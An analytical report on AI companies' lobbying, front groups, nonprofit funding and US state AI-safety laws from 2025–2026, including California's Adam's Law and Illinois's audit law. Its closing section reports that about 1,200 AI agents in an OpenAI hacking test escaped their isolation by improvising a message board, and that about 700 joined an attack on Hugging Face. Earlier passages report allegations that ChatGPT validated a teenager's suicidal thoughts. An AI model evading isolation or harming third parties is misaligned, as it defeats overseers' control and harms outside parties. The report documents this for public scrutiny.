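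After Lorenz and The Midas Project exposed several anonymous accounts on X, Build American AI also admitted that an outside vendor had run them. The admission settles who was responsible for the accounts, but not how closely the group supervised its vendor.

OpenAI's role is less clear. On 1 June 2026 the company said that it did not direct Leading the Future and that groups advocating on AI should not use astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's director, had texted in May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor Greg and Anna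 Brockman had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, its president. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which funds Leamer's group, Build American AI, so their money could have paid for the influencers even if they never donated to the group directly. That would reconcile most of the statements. Without bank records, outsiders cannot show that OpenAI itself paid.

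One of OpenAI's denials was too broad, though. In May a spokesperson told WIRED that the company had "not provided funding or any other support" to either group, which Obsolete, an online publication, called its sharpest attempt yet to distance itself. But Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up both groups, and OpenAI acknowledged that he was consulted when the super PAC was starting. Advice from an experienced strategist is a form of support, even if he gave it only at the beginning.

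### A news site with no reporters

The evidence is much thinner for Acutus, an anonymous news site that launched in December 2025. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project began investigating it after Nathan Calvin of Encode received an interview request from a "Michael Chen", whom Johnston could find no trace of. Johnston (2026) ran the site's 94 articles through a program that detects AI-written text and reported the results in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. The program classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written.

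Such detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also found stronger evidence in the site's public code, which contained a button to generate a story draft and references to an "AI interviewer". The site's automated review had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but Acutus published them anyway. Johnston makes a convincing case that software wrote most of the site while Acutus presented it as independent journalism.

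His claim about who funded the site is much weaker. He writes in the subtitle that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it", but this claim rests on a chain of business relationships. The president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, had promoted Acutus articles and appeared in one as a source. Novus lists Targeted Victory, the consultancy that ran Meta's campaign against TikTok, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC, Leading the Future. Some of the site's articles also repeated the super PAC's arguments.

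Each link looks real, but together they don't show a payment for Acutus. Only about 15% of the articles concerned AI, and many of the others favoured drug makers, crypto companies or Republican Senate candidates. Novus could have run the site for several clients, or written about AI unprompted to please one of them. Futurism called the evidence "not a smoking gun", and OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). Johnston also has a personal stake, because OpenAI subpoenaed him and he says an anonymous account from the same political operation targeted him. An invoice or an instruction from Leading the Future would prove his theory.

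He published it the same month OpenAI faced accusations of hiding its role in a children's safety campaign, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The timing probably made his readers more willing to believe it.

### When a grant threatens independence

Nonprofits that openly accept a company's money have a good case for doing so. Dollar For, which received a grant in OpenAI's second wave, helps poor patients get their hospital bills forgiven and says it has eliminated more than $150 million of medical debt. Refusing the grant would have hurt those patients without improving OpenAI's governance. Joseph Tomás McKellar, PICO California's director, said that the application was relatively light and that his group would keep urging the foundation to give more.

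The critics' theory of the restructuring can also be used to defend charities that take OpenAI Foundation money. Bell argues that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public rather than to its founders or executives. If so, these charities are receiving the public's money and owe the company no gratitude. But directors who also govern the company decide who gets it.

A grant can threaten a group's independence even if the contract sets no conditions, because the group may need another. An average grant from OpenAI's first round would be 39% of the yearly budget of a charity that spends $500,000, but 2% for one that spends $10 million. The smaller charity might have to lay off staff if the money stopped. A single grant with no promise of renewal creates less dependence than years of sponsorship, unless the charity uses it to hire people it can't otherwise afford to keep.

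What a group works on also matters. Dollar For can do its job without taking a position on AI regulation, while PICO is campaigning over how OpenAI's foundation should behave. If PICO softened its criticism, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the money was the reason. Silence is even harder to detect, because a study of submitted comments can't count the ones a group decided not to write. According to Fisman's summary, Save the Children stopped campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks around the time PepsiCo gave it $5 million in 2009.

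Fisman thought that banning such gifts would be impractical, because intent is hard to prove, but that regulators should at least know about financial ties between the organisations that comment on a rule. Disclosure would help most in the comment itself, where an official would see it. The same practice would suit AI safety groups whose philanthropic donors hold strong views about AI. PICO would need only one sentence to disclose the grant in its next letter about OpenAI's foundation, and readers might take the criticism more seriously if they knew about it.

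## 2025–2026: OpenAI, Common Sense Media and the rules for children's chatbots

In 2025 OpenAI was a paying partner of Common Sense Media, a charity that rates films, games and apps for parents. That year OpenAI also lobbied against a California bill on children and chatbots that Common Sense had sponsored. The two then prepared rival ballot initiatives and merged them, which put Common Sense at odds with other child-safety groups.

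### AB 1064 and the veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1064, would have kept some companion chatbots away from children. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an official analysis, defines a companion chatbot as a system that simulates a lasting human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The definition left out customer-service bots but could cover a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

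Under the bill, a company could not offer such a chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, giving therapy without professional supervision, having erotic conversations with the child, and putting agreement with the child ahead of the facts or the child's safety.

Much of the dispute was over the word "capable". Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that a company could comply only by shutting out everyone under 18. They said, for example, that ordinary advice about healthy eating could encourage an eating disorder that a child had not mentioned to the chatbot. This was a serious objection, because a company can make bad answers rarer but can hardly prove that a general-purpose chatbot will never give one. Common Sense thought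 companies should have to meet basic safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to minors.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. He wrote that he supported its aims, but that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using chatbots, and he thought teenagers needed to learn how to use AI safely. He pointed to Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which Newsom had just signed. It requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, and to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for them. Newsom also promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

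Common Sense founder Jim Steyer had called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" that industry pressure had watered down, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. After the veto, Common Sense Media blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Newsom's message repeated the industry's main argument, but that argument had merit, so repeating it doesn't show whether the lobbying pressured him or persuaded him.

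### OpenAI's request to the Raine family

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. They also campaigned for new rules. His father, Matt, told Congress that autumn that ChatGPT had gone from homework helper to his son's closest companion, according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

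In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the family for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this harassment. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly explained why it wanted the memorial records in particular.

OpenAI may have had a legal reason to ask for a list of everyone at the memorial. It disputed that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and people close to him might know about his state of mind and other difficulties in his life. The Raines were also parties to the lawsuit, so they had to expect more questions than an outsider such as Encode. But OpenAI could have asked them to name his close friends, relatives and teachers. Listing everyone at the memorial would mostly add people who knew him less well, and mourners would learn that a company's lawyers might contact them. That could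 reasonably deter another family from suing.

There is no evidence that OpenAI made the request because of the parents' campaigning. The request was part of a lawsuit about their son's death, and it was more clearly related to that lawsuit than OpenAI's demand for Encode's messages about SB 53 was to the lawsuit it came from.

### Two initiatives become one

A week after the veto, Common Sense and its allies filed a ballot initiative that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI filed its own in December. CalMatters reported that critics called OpenAI's initiative manipulative and that it mirrored SB 243, the weaker law Newsom had already signed.

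Each initiative contained a clause saying that whichever got more "yes" votes would prevail. A parent who wanted any protection might have voted for both. OpenAI could then have blocked Common Sense's stronger measure by finishing slightly ahead, even if most voters had approved both.

On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the text and that OpenAI fully supported the measure. Press accounts describe the two earlier initiatives in less detail than the merged one, but the main differences are clear.

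| Subject | Common Sense's initiative | OpenAI's initiative | Merged Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Probably as in AB 1064: a user counts as a child unless the company reasonably decides otherwise | Probably as in SB 243: duties toward users known to be minors | Companies estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to under-18s |
| Companion chatbots | No minors on chatbots capable of erotic talk | A suicide protocol, and a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI | No simulated romance with children, claims of sentience or encouragement of isolation |
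| Advertising and data | Unclear from press accounts | Unclear from press accounts | No child-targeted advertising; no sale or sharing of minors' data without parental consent |
| Audits | Unclear from press accounts | Unclear from press accounts | Independent audits reported to the attorney general, and yearly risk assessments |
| Enforcement | Included lawsuits by private individuals | Unclear from press accounts | Attorney general's investigations and financial penalties |
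| New right to sue | Yes | None reported | Dropped |
| Phones in schools | Banned for pupils | None reported | Dropped |

The phone ban was a small concession because a 2024 law already required California's school districts to adopt policies limiting or prohibiting smartphones by July 2026.

The change to the rule on erotic conversation mattered more. Common Sense had wanted to bar minors from any chatbot capable of it, but the merged Act required safeguards against it. This settled the argument over the word "capable" in the industry's favour, because a company could keep its teenage users if it controlled what the chatbot said to them.

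Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reported the removal of the right to sue, which was probably Common Sense's largest concession. An attorney general has limited staff and can choose to ignore a violation, while a harmed family has its own reason to sue, and its lawyers can demand the company's internal documents. OpenAI was already facing several lawsuits over mental delusions and suicides, so it could see what such a right might cost.

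### Why a deal beat two campaigns

Common Sense's leverage came from parents' trust. Steyer said his group's polls showed that voters of all parties overwhelmingly supported stronger protections. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, was frank about wanting some of that credibility. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, he said building trust was important for "the societal license to be able to operate". If OpenAI had fought Common Sense in an election, it would have faced months of advertisements about children who had died after talking to chatbots.

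OpenAI's leverage was its money, and it pledged $10 million to promote the merged Act. Later coverage attributed that figure to the *Wall Street Journal*. If the $1 million yearly limit on a charity's lobbying applied to Common Sense, an affiliated organisation or rich supporters would have had to pay for most of a long campaign.

Even qualifying for the ballot would have been expensive. CalMatters reported that the merged measure needed 874,641 signatures by 25 June. Another report put the number at 546,651, but that is the threshold for an ordinary statute, and CalMatters described the measure as a constitutional amendment.

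Common Sense risked spending heavily and losing to a measure that added little to existing law, while OpenAI risked losing to one that barred minors from many chatbots and let their families sue. In a deal, OpenAI accepted audits and advertising limits that SB 243 did not contain, and Common Sense gave up the provisions that OpenAI had most reason to fear. The ride-hailing companies behind Proposition 22 had instead taken their measure to a vote, but they could spend twenty times as much as OpenAI pledged.

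OpenAI had another reason to seek allies in California. CalMatters counted three other proposed initiatives that could have affected the company, including two aimed at nonprofits converting to for-profit status. A partnership on children's safety might have made OpenAI harder to portray as an enemy of the public, though it would not have stopped those initiatives.

Steyer presented the deal as a way to get strong rules quickly. He said two competing measures would confuse voters, and that the country must not repeat with AI the mistake it had made with social media. On the call announcing the measure, he compared its protections to seat belts, according to Government Technology. He said from the beginning that he would prefer the legislature to act, and told reporters that if it quickly passed something similar, "that would save us a lot of money". On this view, a compromise that might become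 law was better than a stronger proposal that Newsom could veto again or OpenAI could defeat.

### The case against the deal

Child-safety groups objected to both the deal's terms and how Steyer had reached it. John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which has sponsored state laws on AI. He complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out the advocates who had been working with Bauer-Kahan and other legislators. The tactics also puzzled him. He said advocates usually propose something very strong and then bargain with the legislature, but this measure was already a compromise when it appeared.

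Common Sense's business relationship with OpenAI made the private negotiation look worse. While the two were partners, Common Sense had sponsored AB 1064, which OpenAI opposed, so the money alone does not explain the deal. But the other advocates had to take Steyer's word that he had got the best terms available. That would have been easier to believe if an advocate without an OpenAI contract had taken part in the negotiation.

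In February, CITED and Tech Oversight California sent legislators a letter criticizing the measure's text, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. They said the measure covered only "severe harms", a definition so narrow that it excluded mental or emotional distress. They also warned that it would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections. In its statement to reporters, Common Sense did not directly answer these points but repeated that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country.

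The alleged exemption from existing law was more serious than the omission of a new right to sue. Families can still bring claims like the Raines' without the new right, but they may lose some of those claims if a measure also displaces existing law.

Bennett also feared that the measure would be very hard to strengthen, because any later change would need two-thirds of the legislature. He probably overstated the difficulty, since FastDemocracy lists 59 and then 60 of the Assembly's 80 members voting for AB 1064, more than two-thirds, despite industry lobbying against it. Padilla had a stronger version of the objection. He did not want these rules in the state constitution, which normally takes a statewide vote to amend, and he wanted legislative hearings where the public could comment.

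In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and a coalition of child-safety and technology groups wrote to OpenAI, asking it to withdraw the initiative completely. EPIC (2026) said the measure limited families' ability to sue and set a precedent for companies writing their own rules. The groups wrote that a company with OpenAI's record "does not get to write the rules". They noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and cited the company's disclosure that more than a million users a week discuss suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT.

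The million users are a reason to regulate ChatGPT, since even a rare failure could affect many people, but the figure doesn't show how many of them the chatbot harmed. The objection to OpenAI writing the rules also needs some qualification, because Common Sense said it had written the measure itself, and companies often offer legislators draft language. Unlike a bill, though, an initiative can't be amended after it qualifies, so voters have to accept or reject whatever the sponsors agreed in private.

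In April, OpenAI published a set of child-safety proposals. Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, responded in its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) that the company should "get out of the way of state legislation". Fairplay named a model bill, written by EPIC, that it thought would hold OpenAI accountable. Its director, Josh Golin, called the company's proposals half-measures meant to quiet public anger.

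### The coalition and its funder

OpenAI and Common Sense publicly announced their partnership together, and Lehane took questions from reporters. The dispute about secrecy concerned a separate organisation, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which sought endorsements from other groups.

A state filing signed by Ann O'Leary of OpenAI on 22 January connected the company to the coalition. The filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), is a form on which a company involved in a campaign lists its owners. It gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety", which appears to be cut off. Anyone who found the form could see that OpenAI was a sponsor, but few people check election filings before answering an email from a children's charity.

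The San Francisco Standard investigated emails sent to child-safety groups in February, and several outlets repeated its findings. The emails reportedly described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in the fine print of a flyer. But according to the blog of Mysterium VPN, a privacy-software company, three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on 8 January, the day before the merger announcement, and OpenAI supplied all its money.

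Common Sense met opposing groups in February, and by March the backers had put the initiative on hold and turned to the legislature, according to the online encyclopedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. The coalition then asked some of the groups it had contacted in February to endorse a list of policy priorities. It launched publicly on 17 March, and neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI, according to Mysterium VPN's blog.

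Some groups backed the coalition before they learned who was funding it. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. The leader did not want to say the organisers were "outright lying", but called their emails "pretty misleading". Two of the coalition's fourteen members reportedly resigned.

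That description seems fair. Common Sense did back the initiative, so the February emails were true but incomplete. A group deciding whether to add its name would want to know that the largest company affected by the rules was paying for the campaign, especially if the group had opposed OpenAI before. The omission was worse in March, because the initiative's name might have reminded people of the joint announcement, while a list of policy priorities from an unfamiliar coalition gave them no hint of OpenAI's involvement.

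Futurism's *Open Secrets* called the coalition a front group. The label fits the coalition's funding and founders, but its members were real organisations, and some presumably agreed with its priorities. All of these accounts depend on one newspaper's reporting, so having several of them adds little evidence. The state filing is the best independent support for the central claim, but it shows only that OpenAI was a sponsor, not that it paid for everything. The $10 million pledge was for promoting the Act, and the public doesn't know how much of it went to the coalition.

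Some local coverage reversed the relationship. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition. Someone who heard that would think parents and teachers had organised first and the company had joined later.

OpenAI did not reply when Gizmodo asked about its role. The company's June statement against fake grassroots support was about the super PAC Leading the Future. O'Leary's part is also awkward for OpenAI because in 2025 she defended the company's subpoenas to nonprofits as seeking transparency about the groups' funding. OpenAI could have met that standard by naming itself in the first line of every email.

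Gizmodo also suggested that Sam Altman might profit from the Act's age checks, because he heads a company that sells age verification. The conflict of interest is relevant, but Gizmodo offered no evidence that it influenced OpenAI's position. Critics had spent months demanding that chatbot companies identify children, and any company that agreed would have needed a way to check ages.

### Adam's Law

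On 26 March 2026 Steyer endorsed SB 1119, a new bill by Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), he said the three were "doing what the industry has refused to do". Less than three months earlier, he had welcomed OpenAI's full support. The bill replaced the initiative. There is no sign that the initiative qualified for the November ballot, and no public record seems to show a formal withdrawal.

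The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to none before its June hearing, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Assembly passed it 64–4 at the end of August. By then it had been renamed Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September, and it is now chapter 190 of California's 2026 statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* sets out the law's terms, which go further than the January deal in several places.

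| Subject | Merged Act, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Estimate users' ages | Determine users' ages by approved methods, or protect everyone as a child |
| Harmful conduct | Safeguards against self-harm, sexual content and emotional dependence | Reasonable measures against a longer list, including excessive flattery and encouraging reliance for emotional support |
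| Use and memory | Parental controls, and alerts about signs of self-harm | By default, one hour at a time and two hours a day; lasting memory off, with exceptions from age 16 |
| Advertising | No child-targeted advertising | No targeting based on personal information from chats; some labelled advertising related to the session allowed |
| Audits | Independent audits reported to the attorney general | A first audit by 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years |
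| New right to sue | None | Yes, for actual harm caused by breaking certain safety rules |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of the legislature, or a constitutional amendment | An ordinary bill |

The law avoids the objection that had helped to defeat AB 1064. It requires a company to take "reasonable measures intended to prevent" harmful behaviour by its chatbot, rather than to show that the chatbot is incapable of it. A court can therefore ask whether the company tried hard enough. Teenagers can keep using general-purpose chatbots, and a company that makes little effort to protect them is still liable.

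The restored right to sue covers failures in matters such as crisis responses, default settings and prohibited conduct. A child, or a parent acting for the child, can sue only if the child suffered actual harm. Financial losses must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must be serious. Public prosecutors can also seek penalties for each child affected, with a ceiling of $5,000 per violation if the company was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally.

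The January text was stricter on advertising, at least as Common Sense described it. It prohibited advertising targeted at children, while Adam's Law lets a chatbot show a child an age-appropriate advertisement related to what the child is discussing, if the company labels it and doesn't use the information to build a profile.

Steyer can claim some credit for the result, since he had wanted the initiative to push legislators into acting. The independent audits and yearly risk assessments in the January text also resemble parts of the new law. But in his veto message, Newsom had already promised another bill before either initiative existed, and the Assembly had already voted for AB 1064 by a wide margin. The groups that opposed the deal can also claim some credit, since the initiative stalled after they met with Common Sense, and they got back the right to sue that Steyer had conceded. If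 he had taken the merged measure to the ballot and won, California might have ended up with weaker rules that were harder to change.

OpenAI also claimed credit. On 28 August, three days before the final votes, it wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, saying the bill built on measures the company had long supported, including its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" (OpenAI, 2026). The letter did not mention that OpenAI had fought AB 1064, although the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports that the bill's authors say Adam's Law builds on AB 1064's provisions. The letter also omitted the right to sue from the key provisions OpenAI listed as supporting.

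The letter made it easier for the governor to sign the bill, having vetoed a similar one the year before after industry opposition. A company gives up little by supporting a bill that is about to pass, but OpenAI did accept real legal risk, because Adam's Law covers ChatGPT and exposes the company to new lawsuits. Lecher (2026) wrote in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that chatbot companies could face legal liability if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm.

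When an Assembly committee considered a companion bill with matching amendments, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego said the bill did not go far enough, while a startup group said it would cost small companies too much, according to the California State Assembly. Startups did get some relief, because companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue do not have to submit or publish summaries of their audits until 2032.

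Maria Raine, Adam's mother, attended the signing with a photograph of her son and said the law would help save lives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Most of the law's requirements do not apply until July 2027, so it is too early to know whether she is right.

OpenAI and the Raines may still disagree about memory. The family welcomed the power to switch off a chatbot's memory of past conversations, because they believe ChatGPT's growing familiarity with Adam was part of the danger. OpenAI told Newsom that memory was "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers, since it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns over time. The company also wrote that implementing the law would bring "opportunities to improve key provisions".

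## 2025–2026: when companies and safety advocates worked on the same side

In the fight over SB 53, Encode had Anthropic as an ally and OpenAI as an opponent. Over the following year, OpenAI also began to support laws that AI safety groups wanted, and in the summer of 2026 it let outside researchers examine one of its worst accidents.

### SB 53 loses its audits and gains Anthropic

Encode sponsored SB 53 with two other nonprofits, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it and often helps with the text. The bill's legislative author, Scott Wiener, based it on a report that Newsom had commissioned from AI experts after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener also approached the large AI companies directly, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news article reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025).

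*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, lists what Wiener gave up. The committee had passed an earlier version of the bill 10–0. Wiener then narrowed it "to address opposition concerns" in a new text dated 5 September.

| Provision | Earlier text | Text of 5 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Removed |
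| Companies with the heaviest duties | Yearly revenue above $100 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Published | Summaries go to the state in confidence |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general could make them by regulation | Only the legislature can, with a state department's advice |

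Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). The committee attributed the cuts to opponents' concerns and did not list Anthropic as an opponent. But a company can bargain over a bill without formally opposing it, as OpenAI did in its letter to Newsom's office. The dates are also consistent with a private understanding that Anthropic would endorse a narrower text. The endorsement does not seem to have brought further changes, because the committee was still considering the 5 September text three days later.

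Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would have preferred a federal law. It said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, and that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. A company that already publishes its risk assessments loses little when a law requires them, and it gains if the law binds a less careful rival. The law therefore helps Anthropic commercially, but the safety argument for it is also good, since a voluntary practice is hardest to keep up when competitors ignore it.

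Anthropic also said it still wanted developers to have to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, but it did not ask for the audits to be restored. The 5 September text had just taken a similar power to update the rules away from the attorney general.

Encode got the disclosure and whistleblower rules it wanted in SB 53, but not the audits. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so Anthropic's support probably made it easier for him to sign this bill. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI did not endorse it. Trade groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still wanted changes. They complained, among other things, that the bill spared small developers, who might also build dangerous models. That complaint is hard to reconcile with David Sacks's charge that Anthropic wanted state laws to burden startups.

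The supporters included the Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project, Common Sense Media and several unions. But the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments, so some of the listed supporters may not have accepted the loss of the audits.

*California's newly signed AI law*, an article reposted by Aggregoctt, argued that the law gave the big technology companies what they wanted. It pointed out that companies need only describe how they use industry standards, and that the law neither names those standards nor requires independent checks. This is a fair description of what the law leaves out, but the law does let California fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which was previously a voluntary promise.

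### Illinois requires the audits

In May 2026, Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 315, which closely follows the California and New York laws but adds independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must have an audit every year from January 2028. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the audit report.

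The Secure AI Project helped shape the bill, and both OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that the project, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans all asked for amendments. The resulting changes specified who could conduct audits, protected companies' proprietary information, moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the law created no civil liability. They also added fees and new disclosure duties for developers. Schweikert does not say who asked for each change, but the delay and the liability clause helped the companies, while the fees and disclosure duties did not.

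Trade groups opposed the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, called them an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. Few such firms have the $500 million in yearly revenue that brings a company under the law, although he argued that more would reach it as the industry grew. TechNet objected, more convincingly, that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards.

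*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that New York had dropped a similar audit requirement during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Illinois kept its audit requirement. Its bill passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, supported the bill but saw a gap in it. He told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Wisor wanted outside evaluators to judge the risk itself.

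OpenAI openly said it hoped similar state laws would shape a national approach. In April Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a "de facto national direction of travel". Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, a copy of a WIRED report, says Chris Lehane described passing a series of similar state laws as the centre of the company's AI policy. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company calls this approach "reverse federalism". After the signing, O'Leary, now OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in the Daily Herald that Congress should use the Illinois law as a model for a "harmonized federal framework".

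A few months earlier, OpenAI had backed a different Illinois bill that would have let AI companies avoid liability for catastrophic harm, according to Clawdbytes' *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* (2026), which summarizes the same WIRED report. If that is right, OpenAI was willing to accept yearly audits and fines of up to $3 million while still trying to avoid much larger claims from victims.

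### California's voluntary version

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills on AI auditing. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates "independent verification organisations", auditors with the expertise to judge whether an AI system is safe.

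Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, sponsored SB 813. Several AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under the July text, a seven-member state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for compliance with existing law and a stricter one for safety beyond it. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI. The signed law instead creates a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

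Anthropic endorsed both bills in August. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that OpenAI endorsed them in the hours before Newsom signed them, too late to affect the text. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the companies were endangering humanity. OpenAI gave up very little by supporting the bills, since SB 813 does not require developers to undergo an assessment.

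The two laws could still matter later. They begin to address TechNet's complaint about Illinois, because a state can more easily make audits compulsory once it has registered auditors and agreed methods. California also needs auditors now, because the following day Newsom signed Adam's Law, which requires audits of children's chatbots.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it at launch. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, the use of AI systems to build better ones.

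The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to both groups, quotes the letter as crediting them with "organizational support", which could mean anything from collecting signatures to editing the text.

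OpenAI also issued a company statement, which Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said it believed the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The advocates got a public admission from OpenAI that slowing down might become necessary, but the company gave no date, named no event that would make it slow down, and took on no new obligation.

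OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode less than a year before Encode helped employees with the letter. Because Encode was working with employees, its help is weak evidence that it had reconciled with the company's lawyers or lobbyists. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who had publicly criticised the subpoenas, signed the letter. He wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

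The letter does not seem to have made Encode less critical of the companies. In September, Nathan Calvin was among the first to repost Coxon's thread, which accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The letter also led to new attacks on its organisers over their funding.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another improvised a message board to communicate. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

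On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. METR tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, and Redwood works on methods for controlling them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the investigators' terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist, though METR's copy of the report says he was working for METR on contract.

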